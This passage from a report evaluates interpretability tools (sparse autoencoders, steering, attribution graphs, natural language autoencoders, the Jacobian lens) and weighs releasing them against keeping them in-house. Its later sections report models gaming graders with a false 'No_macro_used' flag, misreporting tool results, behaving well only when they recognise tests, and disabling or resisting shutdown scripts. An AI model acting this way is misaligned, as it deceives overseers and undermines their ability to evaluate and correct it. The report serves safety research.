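The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. Simply comparing the best SAE probe with the best alternative on the test data would have been unfair, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one will win by luck. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.93 in validation and logistic regression 0.92, but on the test data they score 0.90 and 0.91. The practitioner would have picked the SAE probe and scored 0.01 lower than if it had not been available.

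With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, but neither change gave SAEs an average advantage. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and, on eight datasets, tested the probes on altered text, such as translations. Because the validation data no longer resembled the test data in these two conditions, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

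Goodfire, which has built products on SAEs, argues that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they have mostly used clean labels and test data close to the training data. That is true of the basic comparison, but Kantamneni and colleagues also tested noisy labels and changed text. There is a better case for SAEs when information is spread over many tokens. Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method could beat a probe on a single token, but did not consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

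### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which, unlike detection, requires the model to use the feature. It used Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it.

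For steering, another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Here *c*, *i* and *f* are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give a total of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing the concept into a reply that ignores the question.

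| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
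| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |

Comparing the two SAE rows suggests that the labels caused much of the trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated 144 training examples, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a method that only counted words scored 0.914. A language model had written the test passages on request, and their vocabulary evidently revealed the concept, so the detection half of AxBench is an easy test.

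The SAE's poor steering results are harder to explain away. Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model produce it. Simple prompting steered better than every other method, though Gemma's chat models had been trained to follow prompts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They counted how often each Gemma Scope feature was active in each post and looked for features whose frequency best predicted a tag. They then discarded rare tags, as well as features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

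For several of the forums, features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly the same poor scores as Wu and colleagues. Even with the original Neuronpedia labels, the features Jørgensen and Hansen's method had selected steered better than random ones, so the choice of features mattered as well as the wording of the labels.

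The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because the LoRA score is for Wu and colleagues' concepts, while the SAE scores are for the best matches among new and probably simpler ones. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, and LoRA might have too. The study is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but it gives little assurance that an SAE can steer a particular concept, which may have no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

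### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Every test so far started with a concept that had already been named. Many defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong use of SAEs. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect concepts its user already has in mind. An SAE produces a long list of features without being told which concepts to find, and the list may include one its user didn't expect.

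In an early version of their harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE feature that revealed the problem.

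Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's official labels, because many of those labels were wrong.

They then found that the SAE was useful but not necessary, because they could make similar discoveries by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest. Training the probe requires labelled data, so the result does not settle whether SAEs are needed when researchers have a strange model and no labels. In Anthropic's auditing game, which came closer to that case, SAEs did not lead the agents to the hidden motive.

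### Labels in other languages and scripts

Researchers rely on the labels for discovery because nobody can read the examples for every feature. The passages behind a label are mostly in languages common in the training text. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether the labels hold in other languages.

Serbian makes an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version also had a rewording and an unrelated partner of similar length, making 3,600 texts. The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, and labels from Neuronpedia.

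Karne first measured the overlap between the features active on two texts, as the number of features they share divided by the number active on either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| What differs between the texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and reworded English) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
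| Everything except meaning (English and reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

If each text has 15 active features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about eight, while unrelated texts share three or four. This suggests that many features depend on meaning rather than particular words.

The labels were less reliable. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version, and whose labels described the content. These features were inactive on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on reworded English. They were also inactive on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters. The gap grew in later layers, and the labels did not indicate it.

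The figure of four is probably too high as a general estimate. Karne used only features that were active on the English original, which favoured reworded English over Serbian, and describes such comparisons as upper bounds. The experiment also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. The difference between the two alphabets is smaller but more reliable, because the choice of features favoured neither. Anyone who monitors a feature labelled "deception" should test it in every language and script that users write in.

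### Do SAE interventions change only what they target?

People often prefer SAE features for steering because each is supposed to represent one thing, so changing it should not affect the rest of the model. Luo and colleagues, who also found the loading problem with Llama Scope, tested this idea on refusals. They compared switching off a set of SAE features with steering along a single direction, the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it refused and on prompts it complied with.

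With any method, a stronger intervention has more effect and does more damage, so the researchers compared the methods at equal effect and also at equal size of change. They counted a change in behaviour only if the reply was coherent, because an automated judge sometimes scored garbled text as a real change. A second judge checked the main results.

Matching the total size of the change did not make the comparison fair, because the SAE method acted at one layer, while the single-direction method usually acts at all of them. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, a total change of 42 units would mean 42 units at one layer for the SAE method and 1 unit at each layer for the single-direction method. The SAE method looked more efficient in that comparison. But when Luo and colleagues restricted both methods to the same layer, the single direction had more effect at every size of change, by up to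 29 percentage points. Large SAE interventions also reduced the model's general ability.

The SAE method kept a large advantage on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but only against steering at all layers, the same comparison that had been misleading for the 9B model. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE interventions badly damaged the model's reasoning, and the second judge did not confirm most of the apparent effect. When the aim was to make a model refuse more, steering with the single direction preserved more of the model's abilities than the SAE method did. No individual feature turned refusal on or off by itself. These results don't rule out precise control with SAEs, but using sparse features does not guarantee it.

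### Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders

The evidence for attribution graphs comes largely from changing features and observing the output, as Birardi and Paulo did when they swapped state capitals. These swaps show that the chosen features affect the answer, but not that the graph correctly traces how one feature influences the next or includes everything important. Ameisen and colleagues tested the links between features more directly by comparing predicted and measured influence, and found fairly good agreement. However, that test came from the developer and used a model that outsiders cannot inspect.

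Reading a graph also relies on feature labels, so Karne's findings are a reason for caution here too. Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders, because transcoders are closely related to SAEs.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives an outside opinion on NLAs. Neel Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic invited the review. He considers NLAs a decent technique but is not fully convinced that they can detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic had found that NLAs and the J-lens tended to agree about this. Nanda considers that only partial support, because both tools depend on how the model represents words and could make the same mistakes.

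### The Jacobian lens: an invited review and a replication

The review was mainly about the J-lens and was favourable. Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens reads part of it better than the logit lens does. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also tried to reproduce the findings on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. They built their own lens from an advance draft of the paper, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, so the replication tests the method rather than Anthropic's released code.

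| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| English concepts behind text in other languages | Replicated |
| Correct word behind a misspelling | Replicated |
| Unnamed idea that a passage suggests | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Telling the model to think about something | Moderate success |
| Swapping a concept before the model reports it | Weak effect |
| Questions with an unstated intermediate step | Seemed to work, but open to another explanation |
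| Planning in poetry | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

A model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might first work out France and then Paris. It might instead combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without taking the steps in order. In that case, changing "France" would affect the answer only because the model represents "France" and "Paris" with similar directions. Anthropic found that in Claude, swapping the country in the middle layers worked better than swapping the capital, which supports the two-step account. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require separate steps, and that a weaker model or experimental mistakes explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic. These guesses are reasonable, but the evidence for the planning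 and arithmetic findings still comes only from Anthropic's models.

The replication also found that on ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or poetry, Qwen's lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The evidence for this new finding is preliminary, since they chose the prompts by hand and removing the tokens' directions from the activations had little effect.

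Nanda expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting explanations for a model's odd behaviour but much less good at confirming them. In one of Anthropic's case studies, the lens revealed that the model had taken some text for a prompt injection (an instruction planted by an attacker), which Nanda had not thought of. But Nanda expects many false positives and doubts some of the experiments that removed concepts. If researchers suppress the direction for "fake", a model may behave differently because it is less likely to write that word, rather than because it has stopped suspecting a test. In tests with an automated auditor, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings, but much worse at explaining unwanted language switching and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded).

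### From the J-lens to the J++ lens

One of Nanda's criticisms was that averaging slopes over ordinary text is crude and produces noisy directions. Two improved lenses that reduce this noise followed within about three months.

The first, the R-lens, changes how the slopes are calculated. To fit a J-lens, a program works backwards from the final layer, and errors can build up at each step, so readings from early layers are often nonsense. The R-lens simplifies the steps that cause the most trouble. For example, many models multiply two numbers inside each MLP. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. The slope for the first number is 2, so it gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The second also gets 2 × 3 = 6, which makes the total credit 12, twice the output. The R-lens halves both credits. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which offers matched pairs of both lenses, the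 R-lens also treats two other factors as constants, one in the model's rescaling and one in its activation function. These changes don't affect the model's output.

Those lenses use the same settings as Nanda's replication, with 25 prompts, the first four tokens skipped and the second-to-last layer as the target. This suggests that the two projects are closely connected, but not that the review prompted the R-lens. The R-lens improves on the J-lens mainly in early layers. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. The smallest models showed no benefit, and the advantage grew with model size.

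Ayonrinde and Lindsey then built the R-lens's changes into the J++ lens, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. The J-lens gives every token position the same weight in its average, including positions with very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix **J** to each cluster *c*, and combines them with learned weights *w*:

$$\mathbf{J}^{++}_l = \sum_c w_{l,c}\,\mathbf{J}_{l,c}$$

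In practice the weights mostly drop the clusters that give poor readings. The lens also filters out tokens that tend to appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so anyone who uses the J-lens can switch without changing the rest of their code.

In its developers' tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though the developers ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. These improvements don't remove the limits of reading single tokens.

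### Results by tool and use

| Tool | Worked | Failed or did worse than a simpler method | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features for detection | Exposing faults in datasets | Detecting a known concept, where linear probes do better | Finding unknown problems without labelled data |
| SAE features for steering | Some topics, with features chosen from labelled posts | Steering from automatic labels; changing refusals in Gemma 2 9B at one layer | Changing refusals in larger models, compared at the same layer |
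| Feature labels | Suggesting what to examine | Covering the same content in Serbian | Safety concepts such as deception in less common languages |
| Attribution graphs | Finding features that change simple factual answers | Explaining why attention moves information | Accuracy of long chains; refusals and deception |
| NLAs | Giving auditors the general theme, in Anthropic's tests | Getting names and quotations right | How often claims about motives are false |
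| J-lens | Showing unstated concepts, in Claude and partly in Qwen | Poetry and arithmetic in Qwen | Rate of false alarms; J++ lens outside its developers' tests |

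## Releasing tools compared with publishing a paper alone

How much a release adds depends on what outsiders would have done with the paper alone. Almost every study and test described so far used a released tool, but outsiders could have built some of these tools from the developers' papers.

### Counting only the difference

Some projects would not have happened without the release. For these, the benefit is the value of the project minus the value of whatever the same researchers would have done instead. Other projects would have gone ahead anyway, and the release only saved them time and compute. The total benefit is

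$$B = n_{\text{new}}\,(v - a) + n_{\text{other}}\,s$$

The two *n*s are the numbers of projects of each kind, *v* is the average value of a project that needed the release, *a* is the value of the work it displaced, and *s* is the average saving on a project that did not need the release.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 projects use a suite of SAEs, and each is worth 12 months of a researcher's time. Without the suite, 8 of them would not have happened, and their researchers would have done other work worth 9 months per project. The other 12 would have used home-made SAEs or a linear probe and taken an average of 1.5 months longer. The release is then worth 8 × (12 − 9) + 12 × 1.5 = 42 months. Multiplying 20 projects by 12 months gives 240 months, almost six times as much.

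Now suppose 20 projects use a much simpler tool. Only 2 of them needed the release, and the other 18 saved about a week (0.25 months) each. The benefit is 2 × 3 + 18 × 0.25 = 10.5 months, a quarter of the SAE suite's, although the two releases would look equal if judged by number of users.

The difference *v* − *a* can also be negative. For example, researchers who spent months on SAE features for a task that suits a linear probe might have done more useful work without the SAEs, unless the negative result was valuable.

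The compute saved by releasing a suite of SAEs is easy to exaggerate, because few users would have trained the whole suite themselves. Chopra's study of fine-tuning used nine SAEs, so it would take about 45 studies of that size, each training its own, to match the 408 in Gemma Scope's main release. A full suite may therefore take more compute to train than it saves. The argument for releasing one has to rest on research that needs many SAEs at once, and on people who could not have trained even a few.

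### SAEs that outsiders trained for themselves

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) described SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic did not release the SAEs' weights, which would have been of little use without Claude's own weights. Outsiders lacked a comparable tool for a model they could run.

Two outside teams used published methods to build SAEs for Llama models. In October 2024, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. They combined OpenAI's TopK rule with changes that Anthropic had described. In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* added one SAE for each of those two models, based on a design in one of Anthropic's research updates. These releases are not a pure test of publishing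 papers alone, because OpenAI had published its code too. The teams were also not typical outsiders, since Llama Scope came from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, and Goodfire needed SAEs for its own product.

Llama Scope also weakens the case for releasing Gemma Scope, which had come out only two months earlier. Llama Scope covers every layer of its model at the same three sites as Gemma Scope and adds a transcoder for each layer. If Google DeepMind had kept Gemma Scope private, people who wanted a full suite for some open-weight model might have had to wait only two more months. However, He and colleagues cite Gemma Scope as an example they followed in parts of their work, and they might have attempted less without it.

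Llama Scope is a good but narrower substitute. In a manual check of a sample, about 10% of features had no recognisable pattern. He et al. also inserted a wide SAE from the middle of the model into the base and chat versions. Average prediction error rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model, though they warn that chat text may be less sensitive to such disturbance. Kantamneni et al. and Luo et al. have used the suite in their tests. But it offers only two widths and aims for about 50 active features throughout, so it is less suited to studying how features change with an SAE's size and sparsity.

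Most people who train their own SAEs make far fewer. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a new training method and tests it on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. At a weekend hackathon, independent researcher DeLeeuw trained one SAE for a small Gemma 4 model because Google had released no Gemma Scope for Gemma 4 (*BioRefusalAudit*, 2026).

| SAEs | Model | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text |
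|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 | Sample of a public collection, SlimPajama |
| Tests of the new training method | Gemma 2 2B | One | 16,000 to 524,000 | At most 500 million tokens |
| Hackathon SAE | Gemma 4 E2B | One | 6,144 | About 5,000 documents and 22 prompts |

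The amount of training text matters most for rare concepts. A concept that comes up once in 10 million tokens appears about 400 times in 4 billion tokens but only 50 times in 500 million, which may be too few for the SAE to learn a feature for it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also uses Gemma Scope's SAEs as a baseline. Home-made SAEs would make a poor baseline because each team would be comparing its results with something different.

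DeLeeuw's project shows the difference a release can make within one study. DeLeeuw wanted to find out whether a model's features for a hazard are still active when it refuses a dangerous biology request. For Gemma 2 2B, DeLeeuw used a released Gemma Scope SAE on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. For Gemma 4, DeLeeuw trained an SAE in about 35 minutes on Google's Colab service. This SAE reconstructed activations well, but 22 prompts were too few to also teach it to separate hazardous from harmless text, as DeLeeuw had intended. DeLeeuw has not validated it as a hazard detector.

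Even with Gemma Scope, the Gemma 2 results were unreliable. When DeLeeuw calibrated the measure on differently worded prompts, the ranking of harmless and hazardous requests reversed. DeLeeuw also looked up the chosen features on Neuronpedia and found that many responded to general technical vocabulary. Neuronpedia has no pages for an SAE that a researcher has just trained until someone generates them.

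For a narrow task, a small SAE may be all that researchers need. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) flagged unsafe prompts by how unusual their features were, without training on unsafe examples. They fitted SAEs, some with only about 16,384 features, to safe prompts, which a general-purpose suite would not have let them do. On Gemma 4 26B, the better of their two methods had an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.901 for a standard outlier test and 0.983 for a linear probe trained on unsafe examples. A larger SAE might have done better, but these results give little sign that the lack of a Google suite held the work back.

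### Rebuilding the Jacobian lens

Anthropic released code and a demo with its paper on the J-lens, but some people still rebuilt the lens themselves. A post on Apolo's website shows how to make one for Qwen2.5 using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The developer of *JLence* rebuilt the lens and also tested the paper's main findings on four Qwen and Gemma models. The project is a few hundred lines of Python, written from a blog post's description of the method and run on a Mac. Calculating the lens for every layer took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 minutes for one with 9 billion.

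The developer reports that five of six headline findings held up. That count is generous because one of the five is a check that the code works and another consists of anecdotes about what the models "want". The other three are more substantial. When Gemma 2 9B had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. Replacing France with China changed the chat version's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But it also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany, so the change was not specific to France.

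The rebuild failed to reproduce one finding, selectivity. When "French" replaced "Spanish" in Claude's activations, Claude still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish, but in the rebuild Gemma switched to French. The rebuild's developer attributes this to the models being smaller, but also used a simpler method than Anthropic's to identify active concepts. Running Anthropic's own code on the same models would help rule out a mistake in the rebuild, though outsiders still could not repeat the experiment on Claude.

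Others have used the released code. *jspace-lenses* offers lenses fitted with it for five open-weight models, some from the Gemma 4 family. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the code to models that pass text through the same layers several times. They wrote an adapter that presents each pass as a new set of layers, so Anthropic's fitting code could run unchanged. They also fitted a lens to an ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took about three hours. Because they used the same fitting code throughout, differences between the models could not come from different versions of the lens.

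Wang and Reid still needed the paper, which describes both the simple readout used in the demo and a more elaborate way of listing the concepts active in a model. They implemented the more elaborate method themselves, and two results they had obtained with the simple readout disappeared when they used it.

For a tool this simple, reusing the code probably saves days rather than months. AI programming tools reduce the saving further by making it quicker to turn a description into working code, but they reduce the cost of training a suite of SAEs much less.

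### Circuit tracing, with one part released and one held back

Anthropic released circuit-tracer but not the code it used to train cross-layer transcoders, so Draye and colleagues used the library for their graphs and wrote only the training software themselves. They name four earlier open-source projects for the same purpose, two of them for small models such as GPT-2. So at least five teams wrote software for a task Anthropic had already solved internally.

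Some of them would probably have written their own code anyway, because they wanted different features. The lack of Anthropic's code also didn't seem to lower the quality of their work. Draye and colleagues' transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance, which the team describes as matching earlier closed-source work. The main drawback was the repeated effort, though a paper with detailed guidance reduced it.

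### What happened when engineered mice became easier to get

None of these cases has a proper comparison group, but a case from biology is closer to an experiment. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice, Cre-lox mice and Oncomice. Its licences required academic researchers to report their progress every year and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from later products. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to let academics use the mice under a simple free licence, with the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, distributing them. The papers describing the mice were already public, so the agreements changed only access to the mice themselves.

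*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 papers that each introduced one of these mice with 2,041 papers on mice that researchers could easily get throughout the period. The study counted citations because scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, and it adjusted for each paper's age and the calendar year.

Suppose citations to an affected paper rise from 10 to 11.7 a year, or 1.17 times their old level, while citations to a similar unaffected paper fall from 20 to 18, or 0.9 times their old level. Dividing 1.17 by 0.9 gives 1.3, so the estimated effect is a 30% increase, which is also the overall figure Murray and colleagues found.

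| Citations to the affected papers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| Cre-lox mice | +47% |
| Oncomice | +27% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the paper before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had | +13%, not statistically significant |
| With subject keywords new to that paper's citations | +26% |
| With keywords seen before | Small fall, not statistically significant |

Access therefore attracted newcomers and new topics more than it helped existing users do more of the same work. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years that Murray and colleagues counted to 43% later. The gain was larger for Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to get, than for Oncomice, which the Jackson Laboratory was already supplying despite the legal risk. This suggests access matters more when a tool is harder to obtain, but only 28 of the papers concerned Cre-lox mice, so the difference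 may be due to chance.

The results depend somewhat on the assumptions. Slides by co-author Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, include a version of the analysis that lets the affected papers follow their own trend. In that version, the immediate increase is only 14.5%, but citations then grow about 5% a year faster than before. After five years, the increase would be 1.145 × 1.05⁵, or about 46%, so the long-run effect is similar.

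The final version of the study, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against the concern that people would stop making new tools if they had to share them freely.

The citation figures may overstate how much research the agreements added. Some scientists had used these mice without a licence and may have become more willing to say so in print. Others may have switched from the unaffected mice, which would not increase the total amount of research.

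The comparison with interpretability tools is also loose. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months, and the result might still have infringed DuPont's patents. DeLeeuw trained a usable (if limited) SAE in 35 minutes, with no patent to prevent it. The effect of releasing a single SAE is therefore likely to be much smaller than 30%. The mice are a better comparison for tools that most university groups could not afford to make. Even for those tools, the study gives reason to expect more varied research, but not necessarily research that makes AI safer.

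### Which tools gain most from a release

Lieberum and colleagues justified releasing Gemma Scope by pointing to the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs, which they said limited research outside industry. That argument is strongest for large models and for tools that consist mainly of trained weights. Someone with the paper and training code for NLAs would still have to pay to train one for a model as large as Gemma 3 27B. The same is true of large cross-layer transcoders and of full sets of SAEs for the biggest open-weight models.

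With a tool like circuit-tracer, outsiders benefit most from maintained code, mainly because it saves them programming work. A team working from the paper would have had to solve the same memory problem, and might have missed a mistake like the one the library's maintainers fixed in the calculation of unexplained error.

A clear paper is nearly enough to rebuild the J-lens or a small SAE at one layer, if readers can run the model. Released code still makes results easier to compare, and a hosted demo helps people who do not program. But if a developer has to choose, trained weights for a large chat model will probably help outside research more than polished code for a method that a programmer can rebuild in a few days.

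## Releasing tools compared with keeping the work inside the company

Even when a developer releases its tools in full, outsiders can use them only on open-weight models. The developer's own staff can apply the same tools to its most capable model before the public can use it, study how the model changes during training, and search the training data for the cause of a problem. If most of a tool's value depends on that access, a developer may do more for safety by using the tool internally than by releasing it.

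### What developers' staff have found in their own models

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Early versions, saved during training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted the languages that the NLA explanations mentioned. The explanations mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the switch and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian conversation, they mentioned Russian before the user brought up vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

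The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of another language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. An outsider with the same NLA might have suspected this too but could not have checked the training data. They also could not have investigated the behavior in the first place, because the public never received those early versions of the model.

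In another test, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph also showed the early calculation, with features for "ends with 91" already active on the original problem, but only the NLA explanations support the more important conclusion about the model's intentions.

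The later audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying example. The instructions for one training task forbade macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. Mythos Preview used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script, without writing anything about why. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader. This is a single transcript, and NLA explanations can include made-up motives. But the false variable name is suspicious by itself, and anyone who read the script could have seen it.

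Anthropic has also used activations to repair a safety test. When it ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who use this case as their main example of useful interpretability, explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran:

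$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{test}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{real}})$$

Here **h** is the activation and α sets the strength. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtracted direction may also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it might cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

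Anthropic used similar directions on nine alignment tests for Opus 4.6, at strengths of up to a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On six, the model showed almost no sign of suspecting it was being tested even without them. On the other three, signs of suspicion became rarer as the strength increased, both in what the model wrote and in the NLA explanations.

Outsiders routinely subtract directions from the activations of open models, but they could not do this with Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's team has a similar advantage over outsiders with Gemini. The team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour and found some awareness of tests, as well as outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading".

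Some investigations need no special access to a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The Google team read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Anyone with ordinary access to the model could have tried the same thing. Palisade, another research group, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The Google team could not investigate this properly because it has no inside access to OpenAI's models.

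### What outsiders can study

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measured how much researchers' options depend on having a model's weights. For each of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the model in the title or abstract. Of these, 258 needed the weights (242 after removing duplicates). They compared the papers that needed the weights with 137 that used closed models.

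One study sorted what researchers did with models into eight uses. Five were possible only with the weights: further pretraining, compressing a model, combining models, modifying them and testing hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly needed the weights, because companies allow only limited forms of either on closed models. The eighth use, prompting, doesn't require the weights, and it was almost the only thing researchers did with closed models.

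The two totals do not measure how much more research open models produce, because Miller and colleagues chose open-model papers that needed weights and deliberately took a smaller sample of closed-model papers. The difference in the kinds of work is still informative, and it has a commercial cause. Companies could let outsiders see more of their closed models' internals, but Miller and colleagues say that concerns about intellectual property, competition and revenue discourage them. Companies also retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat studies that used them.

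| Access to a model | Read and change activations | Search the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website or programming interface | Little or none | No | Claude, for its users |
| Open weights | Yes | Usually not | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
| Open weights, data and training code | Yes | Yes | Olmo |
| Developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Claude, for Anthropic's researchers |

Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes Olmo, described in September 2026 how Goodfire had used its open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Outsiders could not have done this for Opus 4.6's language switching. It is possible when a developer publishes the training data as well as the weights, which Google, Meta and Alibaba generally don't do.

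The models with good tools are also well behind the most capable ones. Anthropic's largest public NLA is for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. The largest model Gemma Scope 2 covers is Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025. As of December 2026, the models that matter most for safety include Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read activations become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative, but outsiders cannot use them on either model.

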